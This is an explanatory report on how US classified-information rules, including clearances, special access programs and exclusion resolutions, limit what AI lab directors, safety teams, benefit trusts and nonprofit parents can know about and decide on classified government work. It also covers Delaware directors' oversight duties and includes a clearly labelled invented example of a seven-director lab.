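# Board and safety-team authority over classified government work at AI labs

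## How classified work is compartmented and who oversees an AI lab

Several American AI companies supply models to the US government for classified work, which involves information the government protects because its release could harm national security. Directors, safety staff and, at some companies, outside trustees or a parent charity share responsibility for keeping the models safe. US secrecy rules determine who may learn about classified work, and being a director is not enough by itself to qualify. Someone responsible for a company's conduct may therefore have no right to know about part of it.

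The military already uses commercial models routinely on classified systems. In May 2026 the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, reached deals with seven technology companies to use their AI on such systems (Associated Press, 2026, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*). The seven included Nvidia, Google and SpaceX (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). Anthropic, an early supplier, lost its place after a dispute over contract terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

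### Levels, clearances and need-to-know

The government classifies information at three levels, according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. *Acronyms and Definitions*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations' security rules for companies that do classified work, defines that harm as "damage" to national security for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only government officials with written authority can make the original decision to classify information. A company's staff must carry that classification forward when they paraphrase the material or use it in a new document, so a lab has little say over what is classified in its own work.

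A clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level. Under the same regulation, an "authorized person" must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. An authorized holder of the information separately determines need-to-know, based on whether the person requires the information for tasks essential to fulfilling a classified contract or program.

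An engineer who repairs a model on a classified server plainly meets that definition. A director who wants to judge whether the company should do the work at all has a harder case, because the engineers can usually perform the contract without the director's opinion. The definition in the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) is somewhat looser, requiring that the person need the information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function. Supervising a private company is not obviously such a function either.

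A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before it can hold a classified contract, and its employees still need individual clearances. Under the rules, directors, owners and others with influence over a cleared company are key management personnel, who must either hold clearances or be formally excluded from the classified work.

### Why a Top Secret clearance opens no compartment

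The government protects its most sensitive information with controls beyond the three classification levels. Compartmented programs hold this information and are open only to people whom officials have approved individually.

In intelligence work the main category is Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which concerns intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes. An SCI control system sits inside a classification level, most often Top Secret, and can contain compartments and sub-compartments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) warns against mistaking these systems for a level above Top Secret. Common examples are SI (Special Intelligence), TK (Talent Keyhole) and HCS (Human Intelligence Control System). The names of many systems are public and only their contents are secret, but the existence of others is known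 only to people with access.

Outside the intelligence agencies, the equivalent is the Special Access Program (SAP). The Defense Department arranges its SAPs in tiers, with a broad "umbrella" at the top, then compartments, then sub-compartments. The department's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires officials to limit access to the minimum number of people necessary. Access is open only to people who have a clearance and a need-to-know, who pass further security checks, and who will contribute to the program's execution or oversight.

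Suppose a lab's head of safety holds a Top Secret clearance and learns that some colleagues are working on a special access program (SAP). The clearance meets one of the six access requirements in the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024). Someone already in the program, such as one of those colleagues, must also nominate the head of safety and justify the nomination on both need-to-know and contribution. The head of safety must have an acceptable background investigation or be under continuous vetting, meet the program's own eligibility standards, accept the possibility of a random polygraph test, and sign a special nondisclosure agreement. An official designated by the department, rather than anyone at the company, then decides. Under the department's manual, contractors can also access only the SAPs on the list attached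 to their contract.

Because oversight is among the grounds for access, a company's safety staff may be able to qualify. However, the overseers named in the Department of Defense's directive are all government officials, under a committee that the Deputy Secretary of Defense chairs. Some of these officials review every SAP each year to decide whether it still needs its special protection, and they check that the work stays within its approved scope. The directive neither provides for a company's own safety committee nor rules one out.

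How much an outsider can find out depends on the type of SAP:

- **Acknowledged.** The department admits that the program exists and classifies the details. A director without access could in principle hear that the company works on one, unless the company's connection to the program is itself under cover.
- **Unacknowledged.** The program's existence is secret from everyone without authorization. The head of safety in the example above would not have heard of it, and so could not have asked anyone for a nomination.
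- **Waived.** This is an unacknowledged program for which the Secretary of Defense has also waived the normal reporting to Congress.

Congress still oversees waived programs, but through very few people. The Department of Defense's instruction limits access to the chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager of each defense or intelligence committee, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves more. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, counts eight senior members across the defense committees. Even in Congress, belonging to an oversight body does not guarantee access. A contractor with concerns also needs approval from the department's central SAP office before giving SAP material to members of Congress or their staff.

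### Who oversees a lab, and with what powers

A company's board of directors is ultimately responsible for the company, and hires and dismisses the chief executive. Some boards delegate safety questions to a smaller committee, as OpenAI's board has done with its Safety and Security Committee. The safety lead is an employee, usually a senior one, who runs model testing and safeguards.

Two less common bodies sit above the board. A benefit trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some or all of its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects most of that company's board. A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a company, an arrangement OpenAI adopted when it added a commercial arm to its original nonprofit. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "parent" more narrowly, as an entity that owns at least a majority of another's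 voting securities. A charity that controls a company only through a right to appoint its directors could fall outside that definition.

"Authority" over classified work can mean any of four powers:

1. to know of the work;
2. to approve it beforehand;
3. to stop it;
4. to appoint or remove the people who run it.

A body can have power over an AI lab without knowing about its classified work. A benefit trust, for example, could replace most of a lab's board without ever learning that a particular project existed, so the trustees would have little idea when to use that power. Conversely, a cleared engineer may know everything about a project but have no power to approve or end it.

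A board can approve or stop classified work without knowing the details, but it cannot accept some secret projects and reject others if it cannot tell them apart. It can only make broad decisions. For example, it might allow the company to supply models for classified networks but forbid any training on classified data, or it might end government work altogether.

A lab that stops also ends only its own part in the work. The government can continue with another supplier, and has made arrangements to do so. Vincent reported that Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake and said that work on Maven, a military system built by Palantir, had moved off Anthropic's models months before. The move took time, which suggests that a lab's withdrawal can disrupt the work for a while, but it did not end the military's use of AI for those tasks.

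### Three kinds of classified work

How much a lab can see of classified AI work also depends on whether the work is hosting a general model, adapting a model with classified data, or doing research inside a compartment.

In a hosting arrangement, the lab provides a general model to run on a classified network. The lab knows which model it handed over, but it can't see users' prompts, the model's answers or what people do with those answers. Anthropic's model Claude reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the software platform, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the cloud servers, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

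German illustrates such a system with an analyst who asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a walled-off library of classified reports that the analyst has clearance to read, then passes the relevant details to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Systems like this often erase the question and answer when the session ends. The exchange does not change the model, so the lab's findings from unclassified testing should still broadly hold. But the lab cannot tell whether the next question is about ship counts or something it would have objected to. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which carries the opening of an MIT Technology Review report, mentions analyzing targets in Iran among the classified uses of such models.

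A lab's safety stack is the set of classifiers, monitoring and model training it uses to limit what its deployed model will do. On a classified network, the effects of training remain in the model, but conversations go unmonitored unless someone with the right access monitors them inside the network.

In **adaptation**, the lab or the government trains a version of the model on classified data. Most of the lab then cannot see the training material or much of how the resulting model behaves. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could do this training, The Decoder reported. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. Until then, models had been allowed to read classified data but not to train on it. The plan was to test the models on unclassified data first. This training is separate from GenAI.mil,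 the Pentagon's general AI platform, which offers government-tuned models for unclassified work.

Training a model on secrets also threatens the compartments. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read secret agents' reports on Chinese military technology. If one model were trained on all of an agency's files, that analyst could ask it for the agents' real names.

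A safety team's tests of the original model may no longer apply to the adapted one, and the team may be unable to circulate the results of new tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, classified information remains classified when it is put into a new form. A safety report that quoted the adapted model's answers could therefore be classified, and a director without access could not read it.

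When research takes place inside a compartment, the project's existence may be secret too. The Federation of American Scientists gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project that began in the 1980s, as a past example of an unacknowledged special access program (SAP). At an AI lab, the equivalent might be a handful of researchers building a model for a weapon that their own manager has never heard of. This example is invented, as almost any would have to be, because a current program of this type would not be public.

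Special access program (SAP) controls can extend to research that the company pays for itself. Under the Department of Defense's manual, a contractor may use SAP information in its own research and development only with written permission from both the government's contracting official and the official who manages the program. The government can then conduct security inspections of the research, as with any other SAP work. A board could approve the budget for such a project without knowing its purpose.

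## What US security rules require of directors, trustees and parent bodies

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), 32 CFR Part 117, governs who at a company may learn of a classified project. It applies to any company to which a federal agency gives access to classified information. It is meant to protect secrets and contains nothing about AI safety or benefit trusts. It affects the oversight of a lab mainly by dividing the people at the top into those who hold clearances and those whom the company formally excludes from access.

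Some labs may avoid this sorting. Under the regulation, a contract is classified if the contractor and its employees need access to classified information to perform it. A lab that gives a finished model to a cleared partner and never uses the classified network may not need a facility clearance. Its directors then know no more about the classified work than an outsider does, though nobody has formally excluded them. The rules apply in full once the lab's own engineers work with classified data.

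### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, based on a real need for access. Five agencies supervise cleared companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), called the Defense Security Service until 2019, supervises those doing Pentagon work. According to the preamble to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), DCSA also covered 33 other agencies and about 12,500 cleared entities when the regulation came out.

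The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) gives a company 20 days to submit its legal documents and 45 days to submit security questionnaires for the key people who need clearances. The company cannot get its final facility clearance until all of those people have their own clearances.

For a corporation, the legal documents include the bylaws, board minutes, stock records and a chart of any parent companies. Under the Defense Security Service's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018), the company makes a first guess at which of its directors, officers and shareholders it can exclude, and a government representative makes the final decision after looking at the corporation as a whole. That representative would therefore see a safety committee's veto in the bylaws, but might never see one that existed only in a voluntary safety policy.

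The company must also report later changes. When it replaces a director on its list of key people, it must state whether the new director holds a clearance or is excluded.

### The officials who always need clearances

Three officials must hold clearances at the level of the facility clearance, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*:

- **The senior management official** has ultimate authority over the facility's operations. At most corporations this is the chief executive.
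- **The facility security officer** supervises the protection of classified information.
- **The insider threat program senior official** runs the program for detecting employees who might misuse their access.

One person can hold more than one of these posts. A company that processes classified information on its own computers also needs a cleared manager for the security of those systems. None of these posts includes judging whether an AI model is safe to use.

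The company's senior official has the widest duty. This person must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and can't delegate accountability for them, but the regulation doesn't require the official to tell the board about them.

Even this duty may not fully cover special access programs (SAPs) and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). The same regulation lets the government authority that controls each kind of information decide who gets access, and it makes no exception for a senior official who needs access to be fully informed. A program office would have practical reasons to admit the chief executive of a company it relies on, but the regulation doesn't guarantee access.

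The rules provide one limited way to inform other leaders. Each year the senior official must certify that the company has inspected its own security and briefed the other key management personnel on the results. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't limit this briefing to people with clearances, so an excluded director could presumably get an unclassified version. It would cover how well the company protects classified information, not how its models behave.

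### Who else counts as key management

The company must also list anyone who holds a majority interest in it or has "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide" issues affecting its management, operations or classified work. The supervising agency must agree with the list.

This test is broad enough that every director surely meets it. Influence counts even without a final say, and the authority can be indirect. The test also covers management of the whole company, so a person can meet it without any involvement in classified contracts.

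A head of safety who can delay a model's release arguably meets it too. But in practice, the Defense Security Service handbook tied the list to the officers named in a corporation's bylaws, so a head of safety who isn't one of those officers might not be on it. The company would then treat that person as an ordinary employee, who gets a clearance only if a contract calls for one.

Trustees are a harder case. A trust that elects most of a lab's directors clearly has indirect influence over its management, and the foreign-ownership part of the same regulation treats the power to influence the choice of a single director as a possible form of control. But the Code of Federal Regulations defines key management personnel as "entity officials", and a trustee of an outside trust holds no office in the company. Two related texts name trustees: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Key personnel* (1997),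 a parallel rule for nuclear work, and the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), a manual for the department's own officials. In both, the term seems to refer to people who govern the contractor itself, as a university's trustees do.

The test is broad, so trustees with real power over the board probably belong on the list, though an agency could read the wording differently. The lists and exclusion resolutions go to the supervising agency, and the regulation doesn't provide for publishing them. The rules alone therefore don't establish whether any AI lab has listed its trustees, formally excluded them or done neither.

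The agency, not the company, chooses between clearance and exclusion for each person on the list. A lab can't simply get clearances for its whole safety committee, because the regulation limits requests to the minimum necessary and forbids companies to build up "a cache of cleared employees".

### What happened to the rule on board chairs

An older, undated Defense Security Service template listed clearances as mandatory for the chair of the board, the senior management official and the security officer. The federal regulation no longer names the chair, but the requirement remains in the Department of Defense manual, which the department revised in December 2021, after the new regulation took effect. The manual instructs officials to clear the chair of any corporation's board and any directors who could rotate into that seat.

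The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) was still applying this rule in February 2024. Its *DCSA Small Business FCL Briefing* (2024) cites the manual and adds that a majority of directors need clearances if a company has no chair. A lab that does classified work for the Pentagon should therefore expect its chair to need a clearance. The agency can still require this under the regulation, through its general power over key management personnel.

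Most other directors don't need clearances. According to the 2018 handbook, they typically lack the kind of authority that would rule out excluding them from access to classified information, although this varies between corporations. Shareholders with significant control may need clearances. By default, the chair and chief executive hold clearances and the other board members are excluded. Some defense contractors go further and set up cleared committees.

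### Can a company exclude a safety body that has a veto?

To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution in standard wording and sends a copy to the supervising agency. In it, the board states that the person will not need or have access to classified information and that the company can effectively keep it from them. The person's role must also not allow them to "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices "in the performance of classified contracts".

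That last clause is a problem for a safety committee that can block any model it considers unsafe. If the committee blocked a model the military was using on a classified network, the company would stop performing its contract. The customer would probably call that an adverse effect, however good the committee's reasons were. The clause covers what a position would enable someone to do, so it doesn't matter that the committee has never used its veto or would use it responsibly.

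On this reading, the board couldn't truthfully sign the resolution. It would have to get clearances for the committee's members, if the agency agreed, or remove classified work from the committee's authority. The second option is quicker and cheaper. If the board took it, a rule meant to protect secrets would remove a safety control, even though nobody had decided the control was a bad idea.

The older template was easier to satisfy. It stated that excluded directors "shall not affect adversely" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. This seems to be a commitment about their conduct, so a director with a veto could keep it by not misusing the veto.

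The current clause could also be read more narrowly, as covering only people who could damage the protection of secrets or sabotage the work. It would then not apply to a good-faith decision that a model isn't fit for use. This reading fits the regulation's stated purpose of safeguarding classified information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule gives it only mixed support. When a company excludes someone from only the higher levels of secrets, that rule refers to policies or practices "in the protection of classified information", but its wording for complete exclusion refers to the performance of classified activities. The foreign-ownership provisions count against the narrow reading, because they list harm to contract performance separately from unauthorized access.

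Agencies routinely allow companies to exclude most of their directors from access to classified information, even though a board can vote to end a classified contract. This practice is evidence that the power to vote against a contract doesn't rule out exclusion. If it did, hardly any director would qualify for exclusion.

A single director has only one vote, but a committee with a veto can stop the work by itself. Officials seem to consider groups. The 2018 handbook suggests that a university may have to clear its board's chair or a quorum of members, and the 2024 briefing calls for clearing a majority of directors where there is no chair. But the regulation gives no method for assessing the combined power of several excluded people. A company could therefore exclude every member of a committee, one at a time, on the ground that none of them can do anything alone, even though the committee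 as a whole can halt a contract.

Timing might matter too. A committee that can only advise against new contracts affects "performance" less than one that can switch off a system in use. The distinction is imperfect, though, because the Code of Federal Regulations also applies its requirements for classified contracts to bidding and negotiation.

The narrower reading is probably right about ordinary directors. It may also protect a safety body that sets general standards for all the company's models before any contract begins. A standing power to shut down a particular classified system is much harder to reconcile with the wording. The regulation lets a lab ask the agency for an interpretation or request a waiver. To get a waiver, the lab would have to explain why the requirement was impractical or unreasonable and propose other protections. The published rules and guidance contain no decision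 about a safety veto, so it is unknown how officials would answer.

### Temporary exclusion

If a company appoints a chief executive or chair who doesn't yet have a clearance, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* allows it to exclude that person temporarily while the government investigates them. In the meantime, a cleared employee must be able to carry out that person's security duties. The security officer and the insider threat official can't be temporarily excluded, so whoever holds those posts must have a clearance.

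The standard wording for temporary exclusion has no clause stating that the excluded person cannot adversely affect classified contracts. It could hardly have one, since a new chief executive has that power. So the government accepts, at least for a while, that someone can run a company without access to its classified information. This weakens any claim that power without access is intolerable in itself. But the arrangement assumes that the person will soon have a clearance, and that assumption doesn't hold for a permanent safety committee.

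### Parent companies and charities

The supervising agency considers a parent and its subsidiary separately. If the parent needs a facility clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. If the parent doesn't need one, the Department of Defense manual requires it to be excluded from access to classified information. When the immediate parent is excluded, every parent above it is also excluded unless it needs access for its own reasons.

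An excluded parent's board adopts its own resolution. Under the manual, the parent gives up access to all classified information and gives the subsidiary full authority to act independently in anything related to safeguarding it. The parent can keep its shares and its right to choose directors. But safeguarding can cover a lot. If a model failed on a classified system, for example, the subsidiary would decide what it could safely tell the parent, and the parent would have little basis for objecting.

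This manual predates the current regulation, and its wording for parents has no clause about adverse effects. The regulation's standard resolution includes that clause and can name an entity as well as a person, so a charity that can replace a lab's board might face the same problem as a committee with a veto. A charity without a majority of the voting securities may not count as a parent, but it could still have the kind of influence that the key management test covers.

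### Sponsorship, citizenship and the secrecy agreement

A trustee who wants a clearance needs a sponsor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company can request clearances for its employees and consultants, and for key management personnel whom the agency wants cleared. An outside trustee is not an employee and is usually not a consultant. The company could hire the trustee as a consultant, but the regulation defines a consultant as someone the company pays directly, and that payment could compromise the trustee's independence. Consultants can also see classified material only at the company's premises or on authorized visits.

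The regulation doesn't limit an agency's power to share its own classified information outside the contractor system with anyone it chooses. An agency could therefore give a lab's trustees the access they need to oversee a secret project, though nothing requires it to.

Citizenship is a stricter limit, and it matters because AI labs recruit worldwide. Only US citizens can get ordinary clearances; permanent residents can't. In rare cases the government grants a non-citizen a *limited access authorization*, if the person has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available. This authorization never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, so a lab whose best safety researcher is Canadian or British can't send that person to examine a Top Secret system. Under the Department of Defense manual, a company must also formally exclude any director who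 is a foreign person, and must affirm that the director can't adversely affect its classified contracts.

Everyone must sign a secrecy agreement before getting access to classified information, and that agreement is a personal promise to the US government. A cleared director who described a classified project to an excluded director on the same board would break that promise. If someone refuses to sign, the company must deny them access and report the refusal.

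### Who approves access to a SAP or SCI

None of the steps described so far gives anyone access to a compartmented program. The Director of National Intelligence has authority over access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and designated Defense Department officials have authority over access to the department's special access programs (SAPs).

Under Section 117.23 of the regulation, the security requirements for these programs come through the contract. A company must accept them before negotiating to join a program. This puts the board at a disadvantage because the company takes on secrecy obligations before it learns enough to judge whether the work is acceptable. By the time it does, the people who know about the work may be unable to ask the other directors for their views.

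The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can also transfer supervision of a SAP contract from DCSA to another part of the department. According to the Department of Defense manual, this generally happens when the contract's existence, or its link to the program, is secret. Even when DCSA supervises the contract, it doesn't track which contractor staff have SAP or SCI access. So the officials who studied the lab's bylaws may not be the ones who decide which of its directors can know about a program.

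The manual also requires that even conversations about SCI take place in specially approved rooms. A board couldn't discuss it over a video call or in an ordinary boardroom, even if every director had access.

### An invented example

A hypothetical AI lab has seven directors. The chief executive, the chair and a retired general have Top Secret clearances, and the other four are excluded from classified information. One of the four leads the board's safety committee, and another is a Canadian citizen. A five-member trust elects four of the seven directors. A nonprofit parent owns most of the voting shares, elects the other three and has also excluded itself.

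The lab joins an unacknowledged SAP to adapt a model for military use. Officials admit the chief executive and the chair to the program, but not the general, who has no task in it. The lab's head of safety also has a Top Secret clearance, but nobody has nominated them for the program.

| Person | May learn | May say | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | What officials release about the program | Program details only to others in the program | How the lab carries out the work, and whether to seek a way out |
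| Chair | What officials release about the program | Program details only to others in the program | Own vote, but can't put the program to the full board |
| Retired general | Other classified work, where there is a need-to-know | Classified matters only to people authorized to hear them | Own vote on general limits |
| Safety committee's leader | Unclassified contracts and test results | Anything unclassified, subject to the company's own rules | General safety standards, with a doubtful veto over classified work |
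| Canadian director | The same unclassified material, with no route to Top Secret | The same | Own vote on general limits |
| Two other excluded directors | The same unclassified material | The same | One vote each on general limits |
| Each of the five trustees | Public information and whatever unclassified material the lab shares | The same, with no secrecy agreement to the government | One vote on whom the trust elects |
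| Each member of the parent's board | Unclassified company business | The same | One vote on how the parent uses its shares, with no say over safeguarding |
| Head of safety | Tests of the original model, but not of the adapted one | Unclassified findings to anyone the company allows | Whether the original model passes |

Suppose the lab's policy is that the head of safety must test every new model before anyone uses it. A model adapted for a classified program is new, but the chief executive can't tell the head of safety about it. The best solution is to nominate the head of safety for access to the program, though officials may refuse. The board could also have exempted classified models from the policy in advance. If neither happens, the chief executive has to either stay out of the program or break the policy, and the head of safety would have no way to notice the breach.

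Suppose the trustees become unhappy with the chair, who holds one of the four seats they fill, and elect a replacement. They are entitled to do this without knowing about the program. The new chair needs a clearance and may be temporarily excluded while waiting for one. Even with a clearance, the new chair will learn of the program only if officials approve. Those officials could decide that one informed director is enough, leaving the trust's chosen chair unaware of the project that most needs oversight.

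The four excluded directors still have a majority. If they became suspicious, they could vote to end all classified work without knowing what it was. According to the Department of Defense preamble, a company can terminate its security agreement with the department on 30 days' notice, although it would have to settle its obligations under the contracts separately.

But the board has told the government that none of these four is in a position to adversely affect classified contracts. That may be true of each individually, since each can be outvoted, but together they have a majority and could affect the contracts. If they threatened to use that majority, officials could require some of them to get clearances. The agency could also invalidate the lab's facility clearance. The lab then couldn't win new classified contracts, and could continue its existing ones only if the agencies that had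 awarded them agreed.

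## What company and charity law expects of directors who cannot be told

Federal security rules let a company exclude most of its directors from classified work, but those directors remain responsible for the company under state law. For OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies, that is Delaware law. Delaware courts have spent three decades deciding how hard directors must try to learn of trouble inside a company. The leading cases all involve information that employees were free to give the board.

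### The duty of oversight

The modern duty of oversight began with *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). Caremark, a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, paid out about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders then sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. Allen approved a modest settlement because the claims looked "extremely weak", but also held that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. The board can choose how detailed the system should be. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the bad faith that liability requires.

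The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because it hadn't reported suspicious transactions. Its directors won because they had a reporting system and had seen no warning signs. The court said directors breach their duty if they never set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, "thus disabling themselves from being informed" of problems. It treated both breaches as disloyalty rather than carelessness. A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

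In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder got past the first stage of such a case. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had caused three deaths and a total recall (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations, but the court answered that nominal compliance didn't imply that the board itself had monitored food safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). By the same reasoning, government inspections of a lab's classified work wouldn't replace the board's own oversight.

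Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, let most of a shareholder suit go ahead. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the shareholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second. The directors settled before trial. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and created a board committee on aerospace safety.

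Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never put them back. This time Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its new committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Directors who try to run a reasonable reporting system have met their basic duty, even if the system misses something.

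The duty is strongest where the company might be breaking the law. Zurn distinguishes legal compliance from business risk, and cites a 2022 ruling which found that no Delaware case had yet imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Aircraft makers have detailed safety regulations to follow, while AI labs have far fewer. A bad answer from a model on a classified network may not break any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it is unclear how far the law applies to classified federal work.

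The rules on protecting secrets, by contrast, are detailed federal law. A lab's board therefore has a clearer duty to monitor the protection of classified information than the safety of the company's classified models. *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy* (2026) argues that the duty of oversight makes outside national security risks the board's responsibility. That argument could help a shareholder who claimed that an unreliable military model endangered the country, but a court would first have to accept that this was more than a business risk.

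### When the head of safety is an officer

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled that officers owe the duty of oversight too. Shareholders had accused McDonald's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment at the company. The court held that officers must gather information about their own areas and report serious problems upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company, while a head of human resources is mostly responsible for human resources.

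Whether a lab's head of safety is an officer depends largely on the bylaws and on how the board appointed that person. Officers named in the bylaws are more likely to count as key management personnel. Making the head of safety an officer could therefore give that person a legal duty to look for problems and lead to an official decision on whether they may see the classified ones.

If the government excludes the head of safety from classified work, that person can't see part of what they are responsible for. They can still tell the board, in unclassified terms, that the company's safety tests don't cover the versions running on classified networks. The McDonald's ruling probably requires at least that, because a gap in testing is itself a safety problem.

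A head of safety with access could face a harder problem. Suppose she finds a dangerous fault in a model built for a special access program, and the chief executive is the only other person at the company with access. If the chief executive dismisses her warning, she can't take the details to the board. She could go to the government officials who run the program, but they are the lab's customer. The McDonald's case involved no secrets, so it gives no guidance on what an officer in her position should do.

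### What a director may ask to see

Directors ordinarily have a very strong right to company information. In the leading example, Jason Kalisman's fellow directors at Morgans Hotel Group told him nothing was happening while they planned a financial restructuring. He received hundreds of pages of documents the day before the vote. Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, ordered the company to give him even the legal advice it had received before that vote. The opinion calls a director's right to information "essentially unfettered" and holds that a company can't choose which directors get board information. According to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, such disputes rarely reach court because the right is so broad.

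The right has limits, at least for legal advice. Laster lists three limits: an earlier agreement that restricts access, a committee the board forms openly, and a conflict between the director and the company. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Court Addresses the Information Rights of Designated Directors When Conflict Arises* (2018) describes how the court applied the third in a dispute at CBS.

A lab could try to fit classified work into the first two. An exclusion resolution looks a little like an agreement to accept less information, but the court left open how far directors can bargain away rights they need to do their job. A cleared committee fits better, because the board can create one openly even if the committee's agenda is secret. It is also unsettled how much the committee must tell the other directors.

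Federal law provides a firmer reason to withhold the information. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) notes that sharing classified information with someone who lacks the necessary clearance is a crime. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so a Delaware judge couldn't order a lab to brief an uncleared director. The judge couldn't order the government to clear the director either. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and left the decision mostly to the executive branch.

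This conflict applies only to information that is actually classified. An excluded director can still insist on seeing the unclassified terms of the contract, the results of tests on the original model, and usually the number of staff assigned to government work. A chief executive who used secrecy as an excuse to withhold these would be in roughly the position of the Morgans directors.

### Delegation and reliance

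A Delaware board can delegate work to a committee. Section 141 of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers, employees or committees report to them, or on experts chosen with reasonable care. Caremark's directors had relied on expert advice that the company's contracts with doctors were contestable but lawful, and Allen saw no evidence that relying on it was unreasonable.

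A cleared committee could use the same protection. It might inspect the safety tests for a classified model, then tell the full board that it had reviewed all classified work and had no objection. Because a change in wording could hint at an unacknowledged program, the committee might have to give the same kind of assurance every quarter, whether or not such a program existed.

The other directors could rely on this assurance if they had reason to think the committee was competent and had seen enough. A committee of retired generals might be competent to judge the company's security but not the behavior of a neural network. The statute protects directors who rely on what someone has reported, so they have nothing to rely on if nobody tells the board anything about classified work.

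Leaving the matter entirely to the chief executive is riskier. Paul, Weiss's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) concludes from *Marchand* that a board that delegates compliance entirely to management may have failed in its oversight.

### Does secrecy excuse an uncleared director?

No reported decision appears to settle whether an uncleared director is excused from overseeing classified work, though a court could have ruled under seal. Scholarship offers little help either. Verstein describes research on the overlap between national security and corporate law as rare.

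The best argument for the director comes from the *Kalisman* opinion, which treats the right to information as the counterpart of the duty to protect the company. If federal law takes away the right, it seems unfair to leave the whole duty in place. Liability also requires bad faith, and not knowing a secret is hardly bad faith when the director is obeying federal secrecy law.

Verstein found that the government's agreements with certain foreign-owned contractors go further and include terms meant to override duties that some directors would otherwise owe under state law. A court doesn't have to accept those terms, but one court did give weight to such an agreement. In that case, a foreign company owned all of a military contractor, and two of the parent's board members also sat on the contractor's board. The agreement barred those two from classified information. The court cited it as proof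 that the parent had too little influence over the contractor to be liable for its wrongs. The case is only a distant precedent because it concerned the parent's liability to an outsider rather than any director's duty.

The argument for excusing directors is much weaker for the reporting system. The duty of oversight requires directors to try to set up a way for serious problems to reach the board, but it has never required them to know everything. An excluded director can work on such a system without learning any secrets. The director can ask who reviews the classified models, whether that person understands AI, and whether they have ever said no. Under *Stone*, directors are also at fault for "disabling themselves from being informed", and a board comes close to doing that when it signs exclusion resolutions and never raises the subject again.

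An uncleared director is therefore probably excused from knowing what a classified program contains, but not from asking how the company oversees it. In the invented lab with seven directors, the four who were excluded could not be blamed for missing a fault in the secret model. They would be more open to blame if several engineers had publicly resigned over the lab's military work and the board had never discussed it.

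### Does a board need a cleared channel?

Shareholders might instead argue that a board breaches its duty if it sets up no cleared committee or other way to receive classified warnings. For a company whose main product is a powerful AI model, safety is at least as central as food safety was to Blue Bell. If military work is a large part of the business, a reporting system that excludes classified work misses a major risk.

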